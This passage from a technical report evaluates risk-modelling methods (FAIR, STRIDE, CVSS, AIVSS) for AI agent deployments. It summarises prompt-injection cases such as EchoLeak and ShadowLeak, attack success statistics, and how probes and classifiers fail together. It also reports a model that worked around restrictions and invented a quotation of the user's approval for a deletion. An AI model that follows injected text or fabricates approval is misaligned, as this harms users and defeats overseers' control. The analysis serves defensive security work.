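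About 90% of the time, the model gave a higher probability to a computer that later had an incident than to one that did not. Its calibration error was also consistently low, which is good but less impressive when incidents are rare, because a forecast of 0.134% for every machine would also be calibrated on average. Accuracy above 99.8% is even less impressive, since a forecast that no machine would have an incident would be right 99.87% of the time.

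Peters and Eian replaced the experts' estimates with data, so they didn't test the ranges that FAIR analysts normally use. They also predicted incidents, not the size of losses. At 0.134% a week, an organization with 100 computers would have about seven affected machines a year, and most of those incidents are unlikely to be disasters. The study shows that calibrated forecasts are possible for frequent events with good records.

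An estimate for a rare event takes far longer to check. Suppose a FAIR analysis gives a company a 2% chance of a major breach each year. If that is right, the company has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. If the true chance is 10% a year, it still has a 35% chance of doing so. The company would need 149 years without a breach to reject the 2% estimate as too high at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 450 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting a true risk twice the estimate.

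Data from 150 similar companies over three years would also provide 450 company-years, but only if their losses were independent. A flaw in software they all use could cause dozens of breaches in a week, which would count nearly as a single event. Less extreme forecasts are easier to test. If 100 companies each forecast a 10% chance of losing more than a stated amount next year, about ten should lose that much, and 20 would suggest that the forecasts were too low.

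Even then, the test would cover only how often large losses occur. Average losses are harder to check because a few huge losses can account for most of the total. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $50,000 each and the other costs $100 million. The true average is about $150,000, but a record of 100 incidents has about a 90% chance of missing the huge loss and showing an average of $50,000. Loss distributions in risk analysis often have heavy tails, and Cooke explains that with some heavy-tailed distributions the average never settles, because new extreme values keep appearing however much data researchers collect.

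Insurers have more loss data than any single company. Peters and Eian write that researchers have widely studied the size of cyber losses, especially for insurance, but that estimates of likelihood are still largely qualitative. They also cite a rise of roughly 40% in reported cyber insurance claims in 2024. Some of that rise may come from more companies buying insurance, but with changes that large, a forecast based on last year's claims could quickly become outdated.

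Redondo and colleagues also found that organizations are reluctant to share data on harmful attacks because doing so could damage their reputations. If only half of the losses become known, perfectly calibrated forecasts will look twice as high as they should be.

Acting on a forecast may change the outcome. B's high expected loss was a good reason to restrict where the agent could send mail. A small loss the following year would not show that the original estimate was wrong, because that estimate was based on B's defenses before the restriction.

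### Bayesian network versions of FAIR

FAIR assumes that its inputs are independent, which is one of its known faults. A Bayesian network can correct this. It is a diagram whose arrows connect uncertain quantities, with probabilities that describe how each quantity depends on those pointing to it. Peters and Eian note that earlier researchers had used such networks to add dependencies and more flexible distributions to FAIR.

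In the earlier example of a mailbox that might or might not be valuable, a Bayesian network would have arrows from the mailbox's value to both the attempts and the loss, and would give the correct expected loss of $312,500.

It can also be updated as attempts occur. Suppose B faces ten attempts in its first month. If attacks arrive at random times, the chance that the mailbox is valuable rises from 50% to about 93%, and the expected yearly loss rises to about $530,000. In the ordinary calculation, the ten attempts could change the estimated frequency but not the loss per success.

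The network still depends on someone's estimate that a valuable mailbox attracts three times as many attacks. Peters and Eian object that such versions of FAIR need inputs for each scenario, and that these inputs may be unavailable or hard to check. Adding arrows to the network requires more of these estimates, so the network can describe the risk better without being better calibrated.

### FAIR and risk matrices

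A company without FAIR would probably rely on unaided judgment or a risk matrix, so FAIR doesn't have to be well calibrated to be worth using. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood categories on one side and impact categories on the other. Risk matrices are common even for very large risks. Touzet and colleagues point out that the UK's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks.

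Cox's article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008) argues that matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company rates a yearly likelihood as low below 10%, medium from 10% to 50%, and high above 50%. It rates a loss as low below $100,000, medium from $100,000 to $1 million, and high above $1 million. It then rates the risk as high if one of these ratings is high and the other is medium, and as medium if one is high and the other is low.

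| | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small leak | 51% (high) | $101,000 (medium) | High | $51,510 |
| Rare major breach | 9% (low) | $20 million (high) | Medium | $1.8 million |

The matrix ranks the leak first, though the breach has an expected loss 35 times as large. FAIR would rank them correctly even if the estimate for the breach were ten times too high. But if the expected losses differed by only a factor of two, errors in the experts' estimates could easily reverse the order, and FAIR's more precise figures would make the company too confident in the ranking.

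Ranges also record uncertainty that a word such as "medium" hides. Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, asked 38 experts at the British government's information security agency to mark a range on a scale from 0 to 100 for how hard it would be to attack or evade parts of a typical government system. Their ranges were narrower for attacks that people often report publicly. When the experts were unsure how mature a technology was, they tended to rate an attack on it as harder.

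One advantage of FAIR is that numeric ranges make disagreements between experts easier to notice. If one expert gives B a range of 10 to 30 attempts and another gives 200 to 600, the team knows what to investigate, and a week of mail logs might settle it. Two experts who both write "medium" might never discover that they disagree. But Ellerby and colleagues had no true values to compare with the ranges, so their results don't show that experts who give ranges are more accurate.

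### FAIR for AI systems

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has adapted it for AI as FAIR-AIR. It is unclear whether anyone has tested FAIR-AIR's forecasts against actual losses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that AI risk modeling in general lacks this kind of validation. Flood models can be compared with flood records, but waiting for enough AI disasters to test a model would defeat the model's purpose.

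The workshop report suggests validating parts of a model when nobody can validate the whole. In B, the team could count hostile emails in its mail logs to check the estimate of 100 attempts a year, though it would miss any that nobody recognized. It could check the 10% chance that the agent follows injected text by sending 300 hostile test emails. If 30 worked, the estimate for attacks like those in the test would be 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. The team could also time a practice response to a leak to check part of the $20,000 primary cost.

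The 30% chance of $100,000 in lawsuits, fines and lost customers would remain a guess. It accounts for $30,000 of the $50,000 average loss per success, so the team could test most of the inputs and still have no evidence for more than half of the expected loss.

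## Tests on working AI systems and the assumptions they break

A team can measure how often the email agent in deployment B follows injected text, and AI companies and security firms now run such tests on a large scale. But the measured rate is a sound input for an attack tree or a FAIR analysis only if data stays separate from instructions, the rate describes the system rather than one particular attack, failures are independent, and the system has not changed since the test. Most threat models also assume that harm requires an attacker. Experiments contradict all five assumptions, though some are easy to repair.

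### Data that a model treats as instructions

A data-flow diagram of B shows an email as data moving from the mail server to the agent. Under STRIDE's rules, the threats to that flow are tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. An attacker who sends a hostile email needs none of these, because the email arrives exactly as written. The analyst will find the threat only by examining the agent itself and asking whether text can let a stranger act with the employee's authority.

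EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how this can happen in a commercial product. Copilot is an assistant that draws on a company's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider with no account could extract private data by sending a single email, without the victim doing anything. The attack got past several defenses, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had released its fix by June (Willison, 2025).

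Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers through EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3, while NVD gave it 7.5. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over a network without privileges or user interaction. Under the formula, such a flaw can reach 9.3 only if the rater marks its scope as changed. The formula gives 7.5 if the flaw fully exposes confidential data, does no other damage and leaves scope unchanged. The raters therefore probably disagreed about whether the damage spread beyond Copilot, which depends on where they drew the trust boundary.

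Researchers found a similar weakness, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from the service's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the theft in its network logs. A diagram that covers only the employer's machines would omit this route.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents by planting instructions in material the agents read during a task, such as emails, web pages and code. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

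In 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice the headline rate. A leak from B would do damage whether or not the employee noticed, so a team estimating how often leaks happen needs the higher figure. However, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

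Even if an agent could separate instructions from data, it would still have to know which data to trust. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested agents with strong defenses against injected instructions. Attacks that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. Attacks that instead passed off false data as trustworthy, such as a forged sender's name, succeeded up to 50% of the time. To show this threat, B's diagram would need a trust boundary inside a single email, between the sender's address and the message.

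The boundary can also move with the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user has asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A data-flow diagram would look the same in both cases.

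### A success rate instead of a flaw

An ordinary program either has a flaw or doesn't, and removing the flaw stops the attack. A language model, however, can respond differently to the same text, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. An article in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that developers can offer only statistical assurances about prompt injection.

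How a tester counts success therefore matters. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works with counting it only if all of them do. An attack that works half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all of five tries but a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough for someone trying to steal a mailbox's contents.

If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

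1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can send B a hundred emails for almost nothing, and a failed one usually leaves the agent as vulnerable as before, so a 1% success rate per email is poor protection against repeated attempts.

FAIR can handle this if the team defines an attempt carefully. B's illustrative figures were 100 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success each, which gives an expected five successes a year. If each attempt is really an attacker who sends 20 different emails, each attacker has up to a 64% chance of at least one success, and the team should expect up to about 64 successful attackers a year.

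In practice, repeated attack attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

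Success rises more slowly than the formula predicts when some targets are harder than others. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 tries against one randomly chosen target have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the chance of success vary between targets. It also shows that the formula holds for an attacker who picks a new target at random for each try. In the example, that attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success, so spreading tries across targets works better than persisting with one.

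The quality of the attacks can matter even more than their number. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two automated attackers that Gray Swan had built. Both tried to inject instructions into the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended reasoning turned on. In the last column, the models also had Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

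| Claude model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

A FAIR estimate based on the earlier figure for Opus 5 would have been too low by a factor of 34. Opus 5 also went from the second most resistant model against the earlier attacker to the least resistant against the stronger one. Anthropic regards the stronger test as highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers don't know the details of a deployment, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Still, a low attack success rate may be due to a weak attacker rather than the model's resistance.

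The same caution applies when no attack succeeds. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that similar attacks succeed less than about 0.05% of the time, but that limit would not apply to a new kind of attack.

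Companies also measure different things, so a team choosing a model can't compare their published rates directly. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5's resistance to known attacks in one setting with Anthropic's figure of 31.5% for attacks that adapt to the model. Even the figures for one model can differ widely. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user but 3.77% of those hidden in material the agent read, and only the higher figure is relevant to B.

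### Failures that happen together

Many products run on the same few models, so an attack that works on one may work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the results may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer between models.

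Shared weaknesses leave the expected loss unchanged but make very bad years more likely. Suppose 100 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $50,000. The table compares independent failures with a shared weakness that makes either all 100 deployments fail or none.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 |
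| Expected yearly loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |
| Loss if all 100 fail | $5 million | $5 million |

A company with only one of these deployments has a 1% risk whether or not failures are shared, so its FAIR analysis can ignore the difference. For an insurer covering all 100, or a company that runs 100 agents on one model, the difference could determine whether it survives a bad year. A record without incidents is also less informative when failures are shared, because 99 years in 100 would pass without one.

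A product can be vulnerable because of a model its users didn't choose. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests, such as those that appear to involve hacking, from newer models to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack came through it rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood all the attacks, since the requests passed to Opus 4.8 were of a different kind. But a threat model that listed only Fable 5.1 would have omitted the model through which every successful attack came.

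Defenses may also fail together. In its July 2026 report on Opus 5, Anthropic describes two layers as failing independently because probes check incoming text while a classifier checks outgoing actions. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. Putting the layers in different places makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. No attack got past both layers in 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 in a browser, but the report doesn't give each layer's misses separately, so the result doesn't show whether the layers fail independently.

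The September figures show some dependence between the probes and the models. Against the stronger attacker, the probes removed 80% of successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5. An analyst who assumed 80% for Sonnet 5 as well would predict a success rate of 3.9%, about a quarter of the 15.76% that Gray Swan measured. The attacks that got past Sonnet 5 also seem to have been hard for the probes to detect.

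### Changing systems and harm without an attacker

Updates can raise or lower a system's risk, making its threat model out of date. In Anthropic's July browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.7% on its successor, Opus 5. Customers of a hosted service may not control when such a change happens. Microsoft's customers got the EchoLeak fix without having to do anything, but a vendor can also introduce a weakness without customers noticing.

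Even specialists can miss a change in settings. Anthropic's newer models began to use extended reasoning by default, and Gray Swan unknowingly recorded some runs that used it as tests without it. In tests where Opus 5 operated a computer screen, its supposed failure rate without reasoning was 0.39% in July, but the rate was 3.57% in September, after the setting was corrected. Some requests in the September test also went to older models, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

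Permissions also change, as they did when Anthropic made "auto mode," in which a classifier blocks tool actions that look dangerous, the default in its coding tool, Claude Code. A threat model based on the previous default no longer describes how the tool allows or blocks actions. An agent with long-term memory can change even without an update. Chang and colleagues explain that it may store a malicious rule from an untrusted document and treat the rule as trusted guidance in a later session.

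Some harmful actions have no attacker behind them. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation of the user giving it. Microsoft points out that models can also cause harm without malice by performing worse in some languages and dialects.

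An attack tree begins with an attacker's goal, so it has no place for the invented approval. An analyst using STRIDE might classify it as spoofing, if the analyst thinks to treat the company's own agent as the spoofer. The team can enter it in FAIR as an accident with its own frequency and cost.

### How deployment context changes the consequences

AI agents also contain ordinary software flaws. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (October 2026) examined five agent hosts, the programs that run an agent and connect its model to tools. A scan of the hosts' open-source packages found 303 different known flaws. The researchers then looked for flaws that the agent could reach in normal use and found 25 instances, counting a flaw separately in each host where it occurred. They ran tasks designed to trigger each instance and confirmed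 a security effect for nine.

Those nine cases came from five flaws. In three of the hosts, a flaw in Requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, exposed a stored login credential, which then appeared in the text sent to the model. In three hosts, a flaw in another package let the agent save a screenshot outside the permitted folder, but the text the model received showed no sign of this, so checking that text alone would have missed it.

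A team that started with the 25 reachable instances would have far less to do than one that worked through all 303 flaws. In a separate test on 50 cases, checking whether an agent could reach the flawed code flagged all 28 cases with a real effect and 16 without one (100% recall, 64% precision). Ji and colleagues built the tasks to meet the conditions for triggering each flaw, so their results don't show how often these effects occur in practice. For some of the other 16 reachable instances, they lacked the evidence to decide. A new tool could make an unreachable flaw reachable, so the team would have to repeat the check.

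The setting matters for prompt injection as well. In Anthropic's July tests without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% in a browser. The attacks also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the setting alone. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical desktop the chance of a breach was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the chance after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

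Narrow uses can be much safer, even when hostile text reaches the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a system that retrieves entries from computer logs and gives them to a model to analyze. The hostile text reached the model every time, but it caused no confirmed breaches with one planted entry among 50 logs, and a breach in 1.2% of runs with repeated planted entries among 100 logs. An analyst who counted every retrieved hostile entry as a successful attack would have greatly overestimated the risk.

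A system that screens CVs reads every application, so an applicant's hidden text is also sure to reach the model. But the low breach rate in log analysis may not apply to CV screening, because the screener is meant to judge the document it reads, and an applicant only needs to raise a score, not make the system leak anything.

Success rates also don't measure how much damage a successful attack does. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline. In another type of attack, a coding agent adds a backdoor to a company's software. Each counts as one success, but a bank would lose far more than a hobbyist from the same backdoor.

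### Repairs that fit the methods, and those that don't

Teams can fix several of these problems by using the existing methods more carefully. A STRIDE team can treat every source of text that outsiders can write to as a possible source of commands, and add fallback models and outside servers to the diagram. In an attack tree, a leaf can give the chance of success over a series of attempts, and a weakness shared by several branches can appear once. A FAIR team can first simulate whether a shared model has failed, then apply the result to every deployment that uses it. The team can also enter accidents as separate events and repeat the analysis whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

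The moving boundary between data and instructions is harder to represent. The team can't draw a separate diagram for every request a user might make, because an agent that accepts requests in ordinary language has no fixed list of them. An injection success rate is also a poor input for ranking if a better attacker can raise it from 2.68% to 90.93%. FAIR could record this uncertainty as a wide range, but the team would have little basis for judging which values in the range are most likely.

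The team can avoid relying on the unreliable injection rate by assuming that every injection works and comparing what the attacker could then do. The earlier FAIR figures then give an expected annual loss of $10,000 for A and $2.5 million for B, so B still comes first. Restricting where B can send mail reduces its expected loss by 96%, to $100,000. The percentage is the same as when the team assumed a 10% injection rate, because the rate cancels out. The reduction still depends on the 2% chance that data can leave by another route, and a data-flow diagram is well suited to finding those routes.

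## Attempts to adapt STRIDE and severity scores to AI

Some researchers have applied existing scales such as CVSS and DREAD to attacks on AI. Others have rewritten STRIDE's categories or added agent-specific factors to CVSS. They have mostly tested whether these methods produce plausible threats and consistent scores. It is harder to test whether a team that follows the scores fixes the most harmful weaknesses first.

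### Old scales and 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, made an early attempt in December 2024. They took 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types:

- white-box jailbreaks, for which the attacker needs access to the model's internals;
- black-box jailbreaks, which need only prompts;
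- prompt injection;
- evasion, in which small changes to a text make a model misread it;
- extraction of a model or its training data;
- inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data;
- poisoning, including hidden backdoors.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity scored every attack on CVSS, DREAD, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating. The OWASP rating multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score and, unlike CVSS, accounts for financial and reputational damage. The researchers read the models' explanations, questioned answers that looked mistaken, and combined the three models' ratings.

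They measured variation on the numerical scales with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. If eight attacks average 8 out of 10 for damage with a standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficient is about 6%. For each DREAD question, the table gives the lowest and highest coefficients among the seven types.

| DREAD question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5.25% (black-box jailbreaks) | 13.45% (evasion) |
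| Reproducibility | 7.38% (evasion) | 21.06% (prompt injection) |
| Exploitability | 9.12% (extraction) | 14.34% (white-box jailbreaks) |
| Affected users | 6.56% (black-box jailbreaks) | 11.65% (inference) |
| Discoverability | 6.45% (evasion) | 13.03% (poisoning) |

The 21.06% appears to be an error, since the eight scores it is based on give 14.8%. Most coefficients for the OWASP Risk Rating were also below 15%. The highest reported was 82.67%, for damage to availability from evasion, where six attacks scored 1 out of 10 and two scored 0. Those scores give about 58%, but even that makes a trivial difference look large, because the average score is below 1.

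CVSS and SSVC rate attacks in categories, so the researchers used entropy to measure how much the ratings varied. Entropy is 0 when all eight attacks get the same rating and 1 when they split evenly between two ratings. For poisoning, the CVSS entropies were 1.00 for privileges required, 0.95 for scope, 0.81 for attack complexity, 0.54 for attack vector and 0 for the other four metrics. The SSVC entropies were 0 for exploitation and 0.54 for each of the other four factors, meaning that one of the eight attacks was rated differently from the rest on each of those four. Across all seven attack types, SSVC put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category, "Immediate."

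Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing scales are inadequate for attacks on language models because they barely distinguish one attack from another. A team that could make only ten fixes would have little basis for choosing among 47 attacks marked "Immediate."

### Why the scores varied so little

A good scale can produce scores that vary little. If eight poisoning attacks would do about the same harm, it should give them about the same score. Random scores would vary far more but be useless to the team. The researchers had no data on how much harm each attack does, so they couldn't tell whether the low variation came from a bad scale or from similarly harmful attacks.

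They also measured variation within each type, where the attacks are most alike. The entropy of the CVSS ratings for damage to confidentiality was 0 in six of the seven types. But across all 56 attacks, the ratings were 31 low, 16 high and nine none, which gives an entropy of 1.41 out of a possible 1.58. CVSS therefore does separate the types of attack, though not necessarily in a useful order. The published scores average 8.2 for inference and 7.1 for prompt injection. That order might suit a hospital that trained a model on patients' records, but it would be wrong for the email agent in deployment B.

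The scorers may be another cause. On one poisoning attack, Llama gave a CVSS score of 10.0, GPT-4o gave 7.7 and Perplexity gave 5.9. That 4.1-point spread is slightly wider than the range of all 56 combined scores (5.3 to 9.3). Combining the models' ratings can hide real differences between attacks as well as errors. In one OWASP rating, GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical answers. It changed three answers by a point each after the researchers asked for distinct ones, so some of the variation in the study exists only because of that request.

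Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the models' ratings against human ratings of nine ordinary software flaws. The CVSS ratings matched completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC ratings matched for only one. The flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so their CVSS ratings may have been in the models' training data, which makes the close CVSS match weak evidence that the models can rate new attacks.

Some of the combined CVSS scores are also wrong. Under the CVSS formula, the ratings for one black-box jailbreak give 3.7 instead of the published 5.4, and those for two others give 5.8 instead of 7.2. The correct scores vary more than the published ones.

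The most important cause may be that the attacks came from research papers and weren't tied to a deployment. The models had to rate financial damage without information about which company would lose the money. They also used the version of SSVC for suppliers, who decide how urgently to write a fix. The version for organizations that run the software includes how exposed the system is, which is one of the main differences between deployments A and B. Mansour Bahar and Wazan list the lack of information about the target among the reasons for their results. The same scales might have produced very different scores with descriptions of A and B, but the study didn't test this.

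### AI versions of STRIDE

Two different frameworks are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani published one of them in 2021. An analyst using it lists what a machine-learning project produces and uses, such as datasets and trained models, works out how each could fail, and links the failures to STRIDE's six threats. This helps the analyst notice that a training set needs protection even if it isn't in the diagram of the finished product. Mauri and Damiani illustrated the method with a use case from a European research project, which shows how to apply it but doesn't measure how many threats it misses.

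Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six letters and give each an AI meaning.

| STRIDE threat | AI version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake "free GPT-4" service records users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants hidden triggers in training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Missing logs hide the cause of a harmful output |
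| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct a patient's data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Special inputs use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak gets past safety training |

The AI meanings of the STRIDE categories are useful reminders, but they are narrower than the originals. A leak of private mail from B is information disclosure in ordinary STRIDE, but it isn't model inversion, because the mail comes from the mailbox, not the model's training data. An analyst who used only the AI meanings could still find this threat under alignment bypass, but using both sets of meanings would be safer.

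Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rank threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and 5 or less is low. Likelihood depends on how much skill the attack takes and whether tools for it exist, so it measures how easy an attack is rather than how often anyone attempts it.

The researchers tried the framework on a test chatbot running Llama-3-8b, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times, and the attacks succeeded 80% of the time. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around emails to mark them as data, and the success rate fell to 15%. The 15% figure must be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs is 22.5.

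The fall from 80% to 15% is evidence that the two fixes work against those prompts, but it doesn't validate the ranking. Cleaning and tagging the emails would have stopped just as many attacks if the framework had ranked prompt injection last. All 50 prompts were attempts to manipulate the chatbot through text, so the test didn't include model theft, poisoned training data or attempts to exhaust the computing budget. To test the ranking, the researchers would have had to rate several kinds of threat beforehand and then compare the harm each one did.

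The scores are hard to interpret. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rated the injection threat 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact before the fixes, for a score of 20 (critical). Afterward they lowered likelihood to 2, which reduced the score to 10 (medium). But the framework defines likelihood by the skill or tools an attacker needs, and the fixes didn't change those. The new rating seems to reflect the attack's success rate instead, but the score fell by half while successes fell by about four-fifths.

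The impact rating also depends on whether the chatbot can change accounts or read a user database. In the example attack, the chatbot replied that it had made a customer an administrator, then printed a list of passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz treat this as a real takeover, but they don't mention the chatbot having either kind of access. Without it, the model may have invented the reply, and an impact of 5 would be far too high.

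*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoning of the agent's context or memory, unsafe tool use and interference with the model's reasoning. Listing prompt injection in this category makes it harder to overlook than listing it under elevation of privilege.

ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several image-reading models list the threats in a system's diagram, and a reasoning model combines their results into one prioritized list. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 artificial examples, each a diagram paired with threats and defenses. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterward it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use and suggested defenses.

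Bandara and colleagues call the results accurate, but their evidence consists of such examples and of graphs of the models' errors during training. The graphs show signs of overfitting, which means that a model learns its training examples better than the general task. The researchers set aside about 200 examples, a sixth of the total, for testing, but report neither precision nor recall on them. Even good results on this set would mainly show that the models can reproduce the labels on artificial diagrams, not that the prioritized list puts the worst threats first.

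### Starting from assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues developed a method at Intel that drops STRIDE's six categories and starts with what an attacker might want to read or change. It covers eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of that validation, and the settings used to design and train the model.

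For each known weakness, the analyst works out what power it gives an attacker over each asset. There are nine powers, four each for confidentiality and integrity and one for availability. For confidentiality, an attacker might read a whole dataset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe how often the system uses it. A checklist with only one entry for "information disclosure" would treat these very different cases alike.

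The method also has rules for how power spreads from one asset to another, usually becoming weaker. In B, a stranger has complete control over the text of one email. The email is only part of what the model reads, so the stranger can add to the model's input but can't rewrite all of it. Since the output depends on the input, the stranger can influence B's outputs, which include requests to send mail, and this completes the path to a leak. In A, someone who writes a hostile file gains the same influence, but the output is only a summary on a screen.

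Working in this order lets the team reuse its analysis. When researchers publish a new attack, the team checks which powers it requires against the existing list instead of studying the whole product again. The team can also write down its assumptions about parts it can't inspect, such as a rented model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system that retrieves company documents for a language model. Such a case study can show that the method is practical, but measuring its recall would require comparing its results with threats that other people found in the same system. The list of powers doesn't include how often attackers will use them or what the damage would cost, so the team would still need FAIR or something like it to set priorities.

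### The AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, adds facts about AI agents to CVSS. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5, which has the formula

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic score) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor.

The agentic score is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, unpredictability, ability to modify itself, planning toward goals, awareness of context, and opacity. Threat maturity is 0.97 if researchers have demonstrated the attack but nobody has seen it in real use. The mitigation factor is 1 if there are no defenses and lower otherwise.

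A flaw that scores 10 on CVSS and has none of the ten agentic factors gets an AIVSS score of (10 + 0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 4.85, which rounds to 4.9 and is rated only medium. Such a flaw might let anyone on the internet take over an agent's server and get every password stored there. A flaw that scores 5 on CVSS and has all ten factors would get 7.3, which is high.

AIVSS is a poor guide to what to fix first, because a server takeover does the same damage whether or not it involves the language model. With the maturity factor at 0.97, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score needs an agentic score of at least 4.5 to rate as high and 8.5 to rate as critical. A team that sorted all its flaws by AIVSS could therefore leave a catastrophic flaw that doesn't involve the model far down the list. The scoring would be reasonable if AIVSS measured how much more dangerous a flaw becomes because it is in an agent.

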